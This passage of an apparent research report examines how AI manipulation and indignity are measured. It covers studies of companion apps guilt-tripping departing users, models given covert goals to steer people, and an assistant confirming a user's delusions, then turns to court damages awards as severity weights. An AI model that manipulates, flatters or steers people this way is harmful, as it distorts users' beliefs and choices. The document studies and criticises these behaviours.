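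User complaints would be a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. Hinting that people would miss something kept them longest, but when other participants only read one of these exchanges, that hint made them no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral goodbye did.

### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Experiments provide a control group, but evidence from ordinary use has to come from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk of reality distortion (a user forming false beliefs), value judgement distortion (a user handing moral judgements over to the AI) and action distortion (a user handing over personal decisions and actions).

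A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the level of each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of reality distortion, for example, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. According to Anthropic's summary, there was severe potential for reality distortion in about one conversation in 1,300, value judgement distortion in one in 2,100, and action distortion in one in 6,000.

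The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with under 1% in software development. Because programming accounts for around 40% of Claude's use, the overall rate is a poor measure of the risk to someone asking for marriage advice. Low rates can also mean many cases when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

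"Potential" means that a conversation could mislead someone, whether or not it did. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user sending a message the AI had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". They found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

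User ratings would not supply the missing evidence, because an assessor who relied on them would count some of the most serious cases as successes. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated above average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained satisfied.

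Much of this is not manipulation in the ordinary sense. Anthropic stresses that users actively asked for these answers and usually accepted them with little resistance. An assistant that writes a breakup message on request does not bypass anyone's reasoning, although one that flatters a user into a delusion may well weaken that user's reasoning. The studies also used different units. Akbulut and colleagues counted replies, De Freitas and colleagues counted answers to a goodbye, and Sharma and colleagues counted whole conversations. The three sets of figures therefore do not show that companion apps are hundreds of times as manipulative as Claude.

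### Measuring indignity

Researchers have fewer ways to measure indignity. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers and sorted them by principle. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, with 367 for fairness alone. Dignity was one of seven principles that shared the remaining 79, along with freedom and autonomy. The main database search ended in August 2023, so the collection misses most research on current chatbots.

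All the dignity measures in the collection concern how people interact with a system's output. Some are questionnaires, including dehumanisation scales, on which people report whether they feel a system treated them as an object or as less than fully human. People also answer related questions about how respectful the system seemed.

Health researchers have developed similar scales for hospitals. *Validation of Two Instruments for the Measurement of Dehumanization and Self-Dehumanization* describes a questionnaire for 400 nurses and doctors in Greek public hospitals about how they see their patients. The answers fell into two groups, one about denying patients the traits that set humans apart from animals and one about treating them like machines. The scale scored 0.86 out of a maximum of 1 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions.

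A high alpha shows that answers to the questions correlate, but not that the questions measure dignity. The hospital scale also measures the attitudes of the people who might demean others. A chatbot may have no attitudes to measure, so an assessor would have to ask its users how it treated them. Their answers would describe how they felt, not whether the chatbot had harmed their standing. A user who has come to expect contempt might report nothing wrong after a mocking reply, and another might feel insulted by a fair correction.

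Outside raters offer a partial check. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), three trained annotators and GPT-4o rated emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations using the same instructions. The model's scores matched the human average most closely on empathy and respectful tone. But tone is only part of respect, since a chatbot could politely tell a disabled user that people like them should not expect to live independently.

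Some harms to dignity may not appear in a transcript. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of research on AI at work, describes experimental evidence that people may see their human colleagues as less human when AI agents seem more human. A worker could therefore lose standing without receiving a demeaning message.

Rismani and colleagues also found that only 26.9% of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of what threshold would be appropriate. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or dataset, to a harm that users later experienced.

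### Language models as judges

The rates depend on language models acting as judges, because 1.5 million conversations are too many for people to read. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge model against labels from outside experts. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

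The experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model may identify manipulation more consistently than lay people do. But 0.15 is also close to chance, so the sample mainly shows that people have no settled view of the hard cases.

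Even small error rates matter when manipulation is rare. Based on its scores on the clear examples, the judge missed about 6% of real cues and wrongly flagged between 4% and 5% of the replies without one. If it made the same errors on whole replies in the experiments, a measured rate of 30.3% would mean a true rate of about 29%, but a measured rate of 8.8% would mean a true rate of less than 5%. The gap between the two sets of instructions would then be sixfold instead of threefold. This correction is rough because the tests covered one cue at a time.

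Some categories are hard for both humans and models to judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Two human experts agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed far less, at 0.54, on which of four things had happened to the model's original claim. Agreement between a model judge and a human on that question was similar, at 0.52, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the category.

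The judge also made errors, though. When both experts chose the same option out of four, it agreed with them only 44.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.2% on the simpler question of whether the model had kept or dropped its claim. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) also found that reliability depends on the category. Its judge's counts correlated significantly with human counts for every type of uncooperative behaviour, but only weakly for three types of inconsistency. Assessors therefore need to validate a judge separately for each cue, and may get a more trustworthy rate from a broad category than from a narrow one.

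Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their judge's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is an easy test on a scale with only four levels. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones, which matter most.

### Simulated users, small stakes and national differences

Simulated users are cheaper than volunteers, but a model may respond to them differently. Akbulut and colleagues repeated the policy conversations with a language model playing the participant, sometimes as a compliant novice and sometimes as a stubborn expert. The tested model's replies were manipulative 64.5% of the time when it was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a covert goal, more than double the rates with real people. When it was told to help the user decide, the rate was 1.9%. The three instructions ranked in the same order as with real people, so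 simulation may be good enough to compare versions of a model, but not to estimate how many manipulative replies real users will receive.

The same caution applies to the companion-app audit. De Freitas and colleagues describe its 1,200 goodbyes as real. The apps were real, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the researchers chose the goodbye from a prepared list. Nobody has checked whether the apps would respond manipulatively to human users at the same rate.

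Because researchers cannot ethically do real damage to volunteers, Akbulut and colleagues had to rely on changed opinions and small bonuses to measure the effects of manipulation. A volunteer whom the model steered towards the safer fund may even have been better off. Ethical limits also affected the counts, because the researchers could use more adversarial prompts with simulated users than with volunteers.

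The experiments did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, nor did they test techniques aimed at vulnerable people. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion rose with a user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI, and that about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The experiments may therefore provide the least evidence about the people at greatest risk.

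Results from one country may not hold in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in how often they changed their beliefs or acted. In policy and health, they strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign, seek advice or spend money. An assessor could therefore judge them harder or easier to influence depending on whether the assessor measured only beliefs or only behaviour.

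These comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they don't show that AI in particular affects Indians differently. The policy topics also varied by country. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies and the minimum wage, while British participants discussed high-speed rail and taxes on private schools.

### Why a rate needs a severity weight

Better judges and more realistic experiments would improve the counts, but the counts would still give every event in a category the same weight. In the companion-app audit, "You're leaving already?" and a threat to stop the user from leaving each counted as one event. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a reply with a mild appeal to guilt counted the same as one that tried to make someone doubt their own memory.

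Sharma and colleagues' four-level scale ranks cases by severity but doesn't measure how much worse one level is than another. Mild potential for reality distortion, such as failing to correct a mistaken statistic, appeared in about one conversation in 60. Severe potential, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in about one in 1,300, so there were roughly 22 mild cases for every severe one. The severe cases do more harm in total only if they are, on average, more than 22 times as harmful as the mild ones, which can't be determined from how often each occurs.

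## How courts set damages for emotional and dignitary injury

Counts of manipulation lack severity weights, and one possible source is the money courts regularly award for distress and humiliation. Money is a ratio scale, which the expected-harm formula needs. But the size of an award may not match the size of the injury, because courts also award money for other reasons. Depending on the legal rule, a wrong that causes its victim no loss can bring one dollar, $1,000 or $150,000.

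### Jury estimates and presumed damages

Non-economic damages are money awarded for injuries that have no market price. In US civil trials, a jury usually sets the amount. The judge tells jurors which kinds of injury they may compensate, such as mental anguish, but they have no table of prices to work from. Plaintiffs must show that they suffered distress, usually by describing the wrong and how it affected them, but they don't have to prove an exact dollar amount.

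In *Rhoads v. Horvat* (1967), a case about an illegal arrest, a jury awarded $5,000. The court let the award stand because it did not doubt that the arrest had outraged the plaintiff, and the U.S. Supreme Court later cited the case in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978). Another jury could have chosen a very different sum on the same evidence, and experiments with mock juries find that awards vary widely in this way.

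In some defamation cases, the jury can award substantial damages, called presumed damages, without proof of injury. They traditionally apply to especially harmful kinds of false statement, such as an accusation of a crime or of serious sexual misconduct. Supporters of the rule argue that such statements almost certainly damage a reputation and that the damage is very hard to prove. In Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), a credit-reporting agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

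Following the model of presumed damages, an assessor could assign a default weight to harms that are very likely but hard to observe. This approach suits some AI harms better than others. A reply that mocks a user's disability probably hurts most people who receive it. The evidence that guilt trips hurt most users is weaker, since many users in the companion-app experiment simply repeated that they wanted to leave.

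### What a violation is worth without an injury

*Carey* concerned two Chicago pupils suspended for 20 days without a proper hearing. A principal believed he had caught one, Jarius Piphus, with a marijuana cigarette. The other, Silas Brisco, had refused to remove an earring that his principal associated with street gangs. Both sued under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. They offered no evidence of distress at trial, but an appeals court held that they were entitled to substantial damages for the lack of a proper hearing, even if the schools had good grounds to suspend them.

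The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. If the schools would have suspended the pupils after a fair hearing anyway, and the pupils could prove no other injury, they could recover no more than one dollar. Courts award this token sum, called nominal damages, to recognize that officials violated a right that society cares about, without finding that the violation did any measurable damage.

The pupils had argued that unfair treatment by the government always causes distress, so courts should presume it, as they do in defamation. The justices refused for three reasons. Some procedural lapses are minor and upset nobody, and a person may not learn of one until a lawyer points it out. A suspended pupil may also be upset about the suspension rather than the missing hearing. Finally, if the lapse itself causes distress, the pupil can prove it in the usual way.

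The first two reasons apply closely to manipulation. A person whom a chatbot steers with a hidden technique may never notice, and a lonely user who feels worse after a guilt trip may already have felt bad. In the terms used for AI, the missing hearing was a process harm, and the court would award damages for it only to the extent that it caused distress or some other injury.

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986) dealt with a jury that had tried to put a dollar value on constitutional rights themselves. Edward Stachura taught science in Memphis, Michigan. His school suspended him after parents, largely because of inaccurate rumours, complained about his lessons on human reproduction. He kept his salary throughout and returned to work the next autumn. The trial judge told jurors that they could compensate him for his distress and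 then add a sum for the constitutional rights he had lost, taking account of each right's importance "in our system of government" and its role in American history. They awarded $275,000 in compensatory damages and $46,000 in punitive damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial on compensatory damages. Justice Powell's opinion held that damages based on the abstract importance of a right do not compensate for any injury. Jurors have no guide in history or tradition to the right amount, so they could choose arbitrary figures or use the award to punish an unpopular defendant. Nobody could tell how much of the $275,000 was for Stachura's distress and how much was for the importance of his constitutional rights.

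Justice Marshall, writing for four justices, added the qualification that losing the use of a right can itself be an injury, even without distress. If officials stop someone from joining a demonstration, that person loses the chance to protest that day, and a jury can compensate the loss if the award is proportionate. The majority treated old voting cases in a similar way. Courts had allowed substantial damages to people turned away from the polls for losing their vote in a particular election, but not for the general value of voting.

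This leaves some room for counting manipulation as an injury. If a chatbot tricks a user into giving up an evening's plans, the user has lost a specific choice, which might count as an injury under Marshall's approach. Most of the companion bot's million guilt trips have no provable consequence, so a court following *Carey* would award at most a dollar for each. Multiplying that dollar by a million would not produce a meaningful total, because the court chose it as a token, not as an estimate of how bad the violation was.

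### Injury to feelings in British discrimination cases

British employment tribunals have more guidance than American juries, from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Vento v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2002). Angela Vento was a probationary police officer whose colleagues aggressively and unjustifiably criticized her work, character and private life. She became clinically depressed and had suicidal impulses, and the force then dismissed her. A tribunal found that her colleagues had treated her this way because she was a woman.

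The tribunal awarded £50,000 for injury to feelings, £15,000 in aggravated damages for high-handed conduct by the police, and £9,000 for psychiatric injury. The Court of Appeal thought the total of £74,000 was far too high. It was more than a court would have awarded for total deafness with loss of speech under the personal injury guidelines at the time. The judges cut the total to £32,000, including £18,000 for injury to feelings.

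They also set out three bands for future cases. Walker and Clarke (2026), in *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance*, give the current amounts:

| Band | 2002 | Claims from 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: less serious cases, such as a single act | £500–£5,000 | £1,300–£12,600 |
| Middle: serious cases below the upper band | £5,000–£15,000 | £12,600–£37,700 |
| Upper: the most serious cases, such as a long campaign of harassment | £15,000–£25,000 | £37,700–£62,900 |

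*Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury* (Doyle and Simon, 2017) explains that tribunals must take the bands into account but can depart from them. Awards can exceed the upper band only in the most exceptional cases.

The ratios between the bands have hardly changed. The top of the upper band was 50 times the bottom of the lower band in 2002 and is about 48 times now. The amounts have risen to roughly two and a half times their 2002 levels, mostly through inflation. In 2017, the presidents of the tribunals also added 10%, following a general increase in civil damages that the Court of Appeal had linked to new rules on recovering legal costs. An assessor who converted awards into severity weights without correcting for that 10% would wrongly conclude that humiliation had become more severe.

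The Court of Appeal said that "translating hurt feelings into hard currency is bound to be an artificial exercise." It tried to keep the new figures in line with earlier awards that had survived appeal and with awards for physical and psychiatric injury. The bands therefore make awards more consistent, but they are not independent evidence that a long campaign of harassment is 30 times as bad as a minor slight.

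Tribunals also assess a person's treatment as a whole. In the Employment Tribunals' *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, decided after a hearing in February 2026, the tribunal had upheld six complaints of direct sex discrimination and seven of sex-related harassment, among others. It awarded £17,500 for injury to feelings and £14,500 for personal injury. Dividing the £17,500 by the number of complaints would not give the value of one incident, because later incidents may hurt more when they follow earlier ones. An AI risk assessment that only counts individual chatbot replies would leave out this cumulative effect.

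### Guidelines for personal injury

The Judicial College Guidelines list brackets of damages, drawn from decided cases, for physical and psychiatric injuries in England and Wales. The guidelines do not bind any court, and the latest edition raised most figures by about 8.26% to account for inflation (Folan, Allchorne and Fuller, 2026, *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published*).

Because the brackets value many kinds of injury in pounds, they allow comparisons that separate severity scales do not. The bracket for tetraplegia, paralysis of all four limbs, now runs from £428,850 to £533,720 (Scott, 2026, *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)*). The bottom of that bracket is nearly seven times the top of the upper band for injury to feelings. A risk assessor needs this sort of ratio to compare a humiliating system with a physically dangerous one.

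The guidelines can mislead when used to build a severity scale. Where an injured person was fully aware before dying, the bracket for death is only £16,570 to £31,460, so the scale would rank such a death below a serious campaign of workplace harassment. The guidelines do not make that comparison, because the death bracket covers what the person suffered before dying and not the loss of the years they would have lived.

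Some brackets explicitly include indignity. The 16th edition introduced a category for sexual and physical abuse, with a single award covering the abuse, any resulting psychiatric injury and an element for "indignity, mental suffering, humiliation, distress or anger", according to Keoghs' *Damages in abuse claims*. Clyde & Co's *Increase to damages for sexual and physical abuse* reports that the current brackets run from £12,850 for the least serious cases to £197,440 for the most serious.

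A bracket that combines all the harms cannot show how much of an award is for indignity, but individual judgments sometimes do. Clyde & Co's *EWJ v TVP* describes an abuse case under the 18th edition in which the court awarded £160,000, made up of £135,000 for psychiatric injury and £25,000 (about 16% of the total) for injury to feelings and aggravated damages. Applying that share elsewhere would be unwise, because a person can suffer serious indignity without developing a psychiatric illness.

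### Caps and reductions on appeal

Appeal courts often change awards for hurt feelings. In a British case from 1988, a health authority had refused a black doctor a post because of her race. A tribunal awarded her £5,000, the first appeal reduced this to £1,000, and the Court of Appeal raised it to £3,000, although the facts and the injury were the same throughout. In another case that year, the Court of Appeal raised an award for race discrimination by prison officers from £50 to £500.

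An appeal court is supposed to change an award only if the tribunal misunderstood the law or the facts, or if its estimate was wholly wrong, and not merely because the court would have chosen a different figure. In *Vento* the judges thought the size of the original award probably reflected the tribunal's anger at the police. They stressed that they had reduced it only to match conventional levels and did not take a less serious view of the discrimination. A lower award after an appeal is therefore poor evidence that the victim suffered less.

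Legislatures also cap damages. When the doctor's case was heard, Britain limited awards for race discrimination to £7,500. Parliament later raised that limit and then abolished it. US federal law still caps combined emotional and punitive damages for many kinds of job discrimination, from $50,000 at the smallest employers it covers to $300,000 at those with more than 500 employees. The limit for the same humiliation can therefore differ sixfold depending on the employer's size.

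Caps on damages distort the award data that an assessor might use. If a jury would have given three people $200,000, $400,000 and $2 million, a $300,000 cap reduces the last two awards to the same amount, so an assessor can no longer distinguish the bad case from the extreme one. The average award also falls from about $867,000 to about $267,000.

### Sums fixed by law

Some laws fix the amount of damages in advance. In England and Wales, a tariff sets damages for most minor whiplash injuries according to how long they last. In Scott's example, a claimant whose injury lasts 17 months receives about £3,000 under the tariff. A claimant with a back injury that lasts as long but falls outside the tariff receives between £5,750 and £10,420 under the guidelines, although the pain may be no worse.

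Statutory damages do not require the victim to prove any loss. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect people's fingerprints or face scans. A company that breaks the rules owes the victim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the victim's actual losses if those are higher. The scan is the same for the person in either case, so the fivefold difference reflects how blameworthy the company was.

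The law was originally unclear about whether a company owed this sum once per person or once per scan. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff used fingerprints to log in to its systems, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 people, or roughly $1.8 million each. The legislature amended the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count only once.

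Whether damages are set per reply or per user would also have a large effect on the companion chatbot. At $1,000 per manipulative reply, one million such replies a month would cost the company $12 billion a year, while at $1,000 per user it would owe its million users at most $1 billion in total. An assessor has to check whether a legal sum applies to an event, a person or a whole course of conduct before using it as a severity weight.

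The amounts for sexual images are much higher. Since 2022, US federal law has let people claim $150,000 from someone who discloses their intimate images without consent. The version of the DEFIANCE Act that the Senate passed in January 2026 applied the same figure to sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) and raised it to $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

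Lawmakers seem to have had a single perpetrator and a single victim in mind. If each of the roughly 6,700 sexualised images that Grok produced in its peak hour had shown a different person entitled to $150,000, damages for that hour would have been about $1 billion. That may be a reason to stop such a system quickly, but it does not show that an hour of those images does as much harm as $1 billion of lost savings.

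### What technology verdicts imply per person

In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco decided Rodriguez v. Google, a class action brought for about 98 million users. The case is relevant to AI risk assessment because it concerned deception without an obvious financial loss. Turning off a switch in Google's account settings was supposed to stop the company from collecting data about what people did in other companies' apps. The jury found that Google had deceived users about the switch and kept collecting the data after they turned it off, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025).

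The jury awarded $425.7 million, or about $4.34 per user. *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs had asked for more than $31 billion, or about $316 each. Fortune (2025) counts 98 million smartphones instead of users, so someone who owned two phones may be counted twice. The case covered just over eight years, so a person affected for the whole period would receive about 53 cents a year.

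The award included no punitive damages because the jury found that Google had not acted with malice, according to Claims Journal's *Jury Rules Google Must Pay $425 Million in Class Action Over Privacy* (2025). MLex reports that the jury also rejected a claim under a California law on computer data that could have led to a much larger award. Google said it would appeal.

The award is therefore an unusually clear example of compensation for deception. But it averages over people who cared a great deal about their privacy and people who had forgotten about the switch, and the jury never heard from most of them. An assessor could use $4.34 as a rough average for a similar deception affecting a similar population, but not as an estimate of the harm to a user who relied on the switch to hide something sensitive.

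In March 2026, after a five-week trial, a jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google in a social media addiction case, according to Herrera (2026), in *The lawyer who beat Meta in a landmark addiction trial says*. The only plaintiff was a young woman who blamed the companies' products for damage to her mental health.

| Case or law | Total | People | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
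| Rodriguez v. Google, verdict | $425.7 million | 98 million | $4.34 |
| Illinois biometric law, negligent violation | – | – | $1,000 |
| Illinois biometric law, reckless or intentional violation | – | – | $5,000 |
| US law on disclosing intimate images | – | – | $150,000 |
| Social media addiction, verdict | $6 million | 1 | $6 million |

The last figure is about 1.4 million times the first. Some of that gap reflects real differences in harm, since years of serious psychological injury are far worse than an unwanted data collection. But the procedures also differed. The addiction plaintiff's lawyers could describe one person's life in detail over five weeks, while the Google jury had to set one total for a population the size of a large country. Large verdicts also often include punitive damages, which anyone using the verdicts to measure injury would have to subtract. And a plaintiff whose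 lawyers choose her case for an early trial is unlikely to be typical of social media users.

An assessor also cannot apply $6 million to every heavy user. If even one in 1,000 of the companion chatbot's million users had a comparable claim, the total would be $6 billion. To justify that total, the assessor would need evidence that those 1,000 people had suffered comparable injuries and that the chatbot had caused them.

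### Chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits over chatbots could eventually provide more direct evidence. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 were pending against OpenAI alone by 8 June 2026. A week earlier, Florida had become the first US state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. The company behind the companion app Character.AI had settled claims against it.

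Courts have also refused to apply Section 230, a US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, to claims about chatbots. Those rulings allow cases to continue without deciding whether a chatbot caused a particular injury or how much the injury is worth.

The settlements do not supply that figure either, because a company may pay to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the risk of a much larger verdict, and a family may accept less than it thinks it deserves to avoid a trial. Even a full trial might reveal little about manipulation on its own, because claims like Florida's concern deaths and any damages would mostly measure outcome harm. A user who stayed in a conversation for two minutes because of a guilt trip has little reason to sue, so the courts may never hear that case.

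### Compensation, vindication and deterrence

Courts award damages to compensate a victim, vindicate a right or deter future wrongdoing, and only compensation is meant to measure how badly someone was hurt. Compensatory awards are therefore the best source of severity weights, provided the assessor removes punitive damages, adjusts for caps on damages and checks what each award covers.

Vindication is closer to a yes-or-no finding. The dollar in *Carey* shows that officials broke a rule that protects everyone, but the amount would be the same for a small lapse as for a large one. A company could similarly record process harm without putting a price on it by reporting how many times its chatbot manipulated people, whether or not anyone was worse off.

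Damages meant to deter depend on how often wrongdoers get caught. Suppose a privacy violation does $10 of harm, but only one victim in 100 sues. A company that pays each successful claimant $10 bears 1% of the harm it causes. To make the company bear the full cost, a court has to award each claimant $1,000. That is a sensible penalty, but it overstates the harm to each victim by a factor of 100. Regulators who had a severity weight for a harm could use this reasoning to set a fine, but they could not infer the weight from a fine without knowing how often victims sue.

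Real awards mix compensation with vindication. British tribunals are supposed to compensate without punishing, but the Court of Appeal accepted that very low awards would weaken respect for discrimination law. It advised against awards below £500 because a smaller sum might not properly recognise the injury. That minimum, now £1,300, is partly vindication, so it probably overstates the distress in the mildest cases.

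It can still help to compare the companion chatbot's 2,000 mocking replies a month with its one million guilt trips. If each mocking reply counts as £1,300, the bottom of the lower band, the 2,000 replies total £2.6 million. The guilt trips then do more harm in total only if each counts as more than £2.60. If each mocking reply counts as £12,600, the top of the lower band, that threshold rises to £25.20.

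Both thresholds may be too high. People who win discrimination cases have usually suffered enough to spend months or years pursuing a claim, and an insult from a manager who controls someone's job may hurt more than the same words from a chatbot. If a typical mocking reply warranted only £130 in damages, the million guilt trips would be the greater harm if each warranted more than 26 pence.

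## Why damages awards vary and how to make them more consistent

Legal awards are useful as severity weights only if a second jury would award roughly the same sum on the same facts. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) tested this for punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation to the victim. It found that groups of people largely agree on how badly a company behaved but disagree widely on how much it should pay.

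### Shared outrage and scattered dollars

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which an injured person had sued a company. In one, a six-year-old swallowed many allergy pills from a bottle whose safety cap failed much more often than any other in the industry. The company knew it was ignoring a federal rule. In another, a 75-year-old woman hurt her back while following an exercise video meant for people in good shape. In every case, the jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in four cases, the severity of the injury, making 28 versions in all.

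Each participant answered one of three questions. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 (completely acceptable) to 6 (absolutely outrageous). Others rated how severely it should be punished, from 0 (no punishment) to 6 (extremely severe punishment). The rest wrote down a dollar amount, with no upper limit.

To estimate how consistent juries would be, the researchers drew 12 answers at random for each of the 28 versions and treated the median as a jury's verdict. They then repeated this with new draws and compared the two sets of verdicts. The correlation between sets, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment but only 0.42 for dollars. In the pill case with a large company and a severe injury, 95% of the simulated verdicts fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

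Men and women, rich and poor, and white, black and Hispanic participants ranked the cases for punishment in almost the same order, although women were slightly more severe. Individuals agreed less than these group averages suggest. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that collected this research, notes that individual participants' rankings correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. An assessor who wanted stable ratings would need a panel rather than a single rater.

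The three questions also measured different things. A worse injury had no effect on outrage and a small effect on punishment ratings, but it raised the average award from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. A larger company did not significantly change either rating, yet the average award nearly doubled, from $526,000 to $1.01 million. Neither outrage ratings nor punitive awards therefore directly measure the severity of an injury, because outrage ratings reflect the company's conduct and punitive awards partly reflect the defendant's wealth.

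### Why agreement disappears in dollars

The rating scales had labels, so participants knew roughly what a 5 meant. A dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and jurors cannot tell how much punishment $1 million represents.

Psychologists see the same problem when they ask people to put numbers on the loudness of sounds. They usually give everyone a reference point, called a modulus, such as a particular sound that counts as 5. Without a modulus, each listener chooses their own, so one might rate a sound 200 and another might rate it 10. If the first listener then rates a louder sound 500, the second will probably rate it about 25. Both hear the louder sound as two and a half times as loud as the other, although their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

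If jurors behave in the same way, they can agree on how cases compare but choose very different sums. These differences are less of a problem for risk assessors than for courts, because comparing harms requires ratios, not absolute amounts. Suppose one person values a chatbot's mocking reply at $2,000 and a guilt trip at $20, while another values them at $100 and $1. Both think the mocking reply is 100 times as bad. An assessor can recover that ratio only if the same person judges both harms, but a real jury normally decides one case.

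People also distinguish less between mild and serious cases when they judge them one at a time. Participants rated their first case before seeing any others, and these ratings tended to fall nearer the middle of the scale than ratings made with other cases for comparison.

### What deliberation does to awards

The members of the simulated juries never talked to each other, and discussion might have brought the juries' awards closer together. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, tested this with 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury watched a video of one of 15 personal injury cases, including short closing arguments from both sides. Members first recorded a private judgement and then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Each jury was asked for a dollar award and a punishment rating,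 this time from 0 to 8.

The table groups the cases by the size of their awards. The ratings are averages, and each dollar figure is the average of the median awards in five cases.

| Cases | Rating before discussion | Jury's rating | Award before discussion | Jury's award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3.7 million |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
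| Five lowest | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

Discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. It also increased large awards about fivefold. Schkade and colleagues say that small awards shrank, but the averages in the bottom row do not show this, probably because many of those awards were already zero. According to Feigenson, the published version of the study found that dollar awards shifted only upwards.

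Sunstein (2024) notes in *The outrage heuristic* that in 27% of cases, the jury's verdict matched or exceeded the highest sum any member had privately proposed. Members of one jury had proposed between $200,000 and $10 million, and they settled on $15 million.

Psychologists call this pattern group polarisation and explain it in two main ways. People adjust their views to compare well with the rest of the group, and a group that leans one way hears mostly arguments for that side. Feigenson offers a more favourable reading, in which jurors raise their awards because they hear good arguments they had not thought of. The researchers did not analyse what jurors said to each other, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

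Discussion did not make juries' dollar awards consistent. The correlation between sets of juries was 0.69 for punishment ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards. Even among juries that chose a punishment rating of 4 out of 8, the middle 80% of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million.

Risk assessors can avoid some of this variation because they don't have to follow courtroom traditions. They can collect ratings privately, take the median, and use more people. When Sunstein and colleagues increased their simulated juries from 12 members to 30, the correlation between different juries' dollar awards rose from 0.42 to 0.80.

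### Anchoring by the plaintiff's request

In both experiments, jurors set awards without hearing how much the plaintiff wanted. Sunstein and colleagues also describe a separate experiment by Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne, in which awards depended partly on the sum the plaintiff requested. This is probably anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have already seen, even if it is a poor guide to the answer.

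Anchoring is stronger when people are unsure, and the Texas participants tended to say that choosing a dollar amount was the hardest part of their task. In cases about pain and suffering, some jurors split the difference between the two sides' figures, and others multiply the medical bills. Legal caps on damages can also act as anchors. Experiments suggest that a cap can pull awards up towards the limit and make them more variable.

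An anchor can make awards more predictable without making them more accurate. If every plaintiff with a certain injury asked for $1 million, awards might cluster, but partly around a number the lawyers chose. The $4.34 per user in Rodriguez v. Google may depend partly on the plaintiffs' request for more than $31 billion, and nobody knows what the same jury would have awarded if they had requested $3 billion.

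The wording of the question also affects awards. In one experiment, jurors asked how much a person would have demanded beforehand to accept an injury awarded about twice as much as those asked what would make the person whole afterwards. Surveys about payment have a similar problem.

### Evidence from real awards

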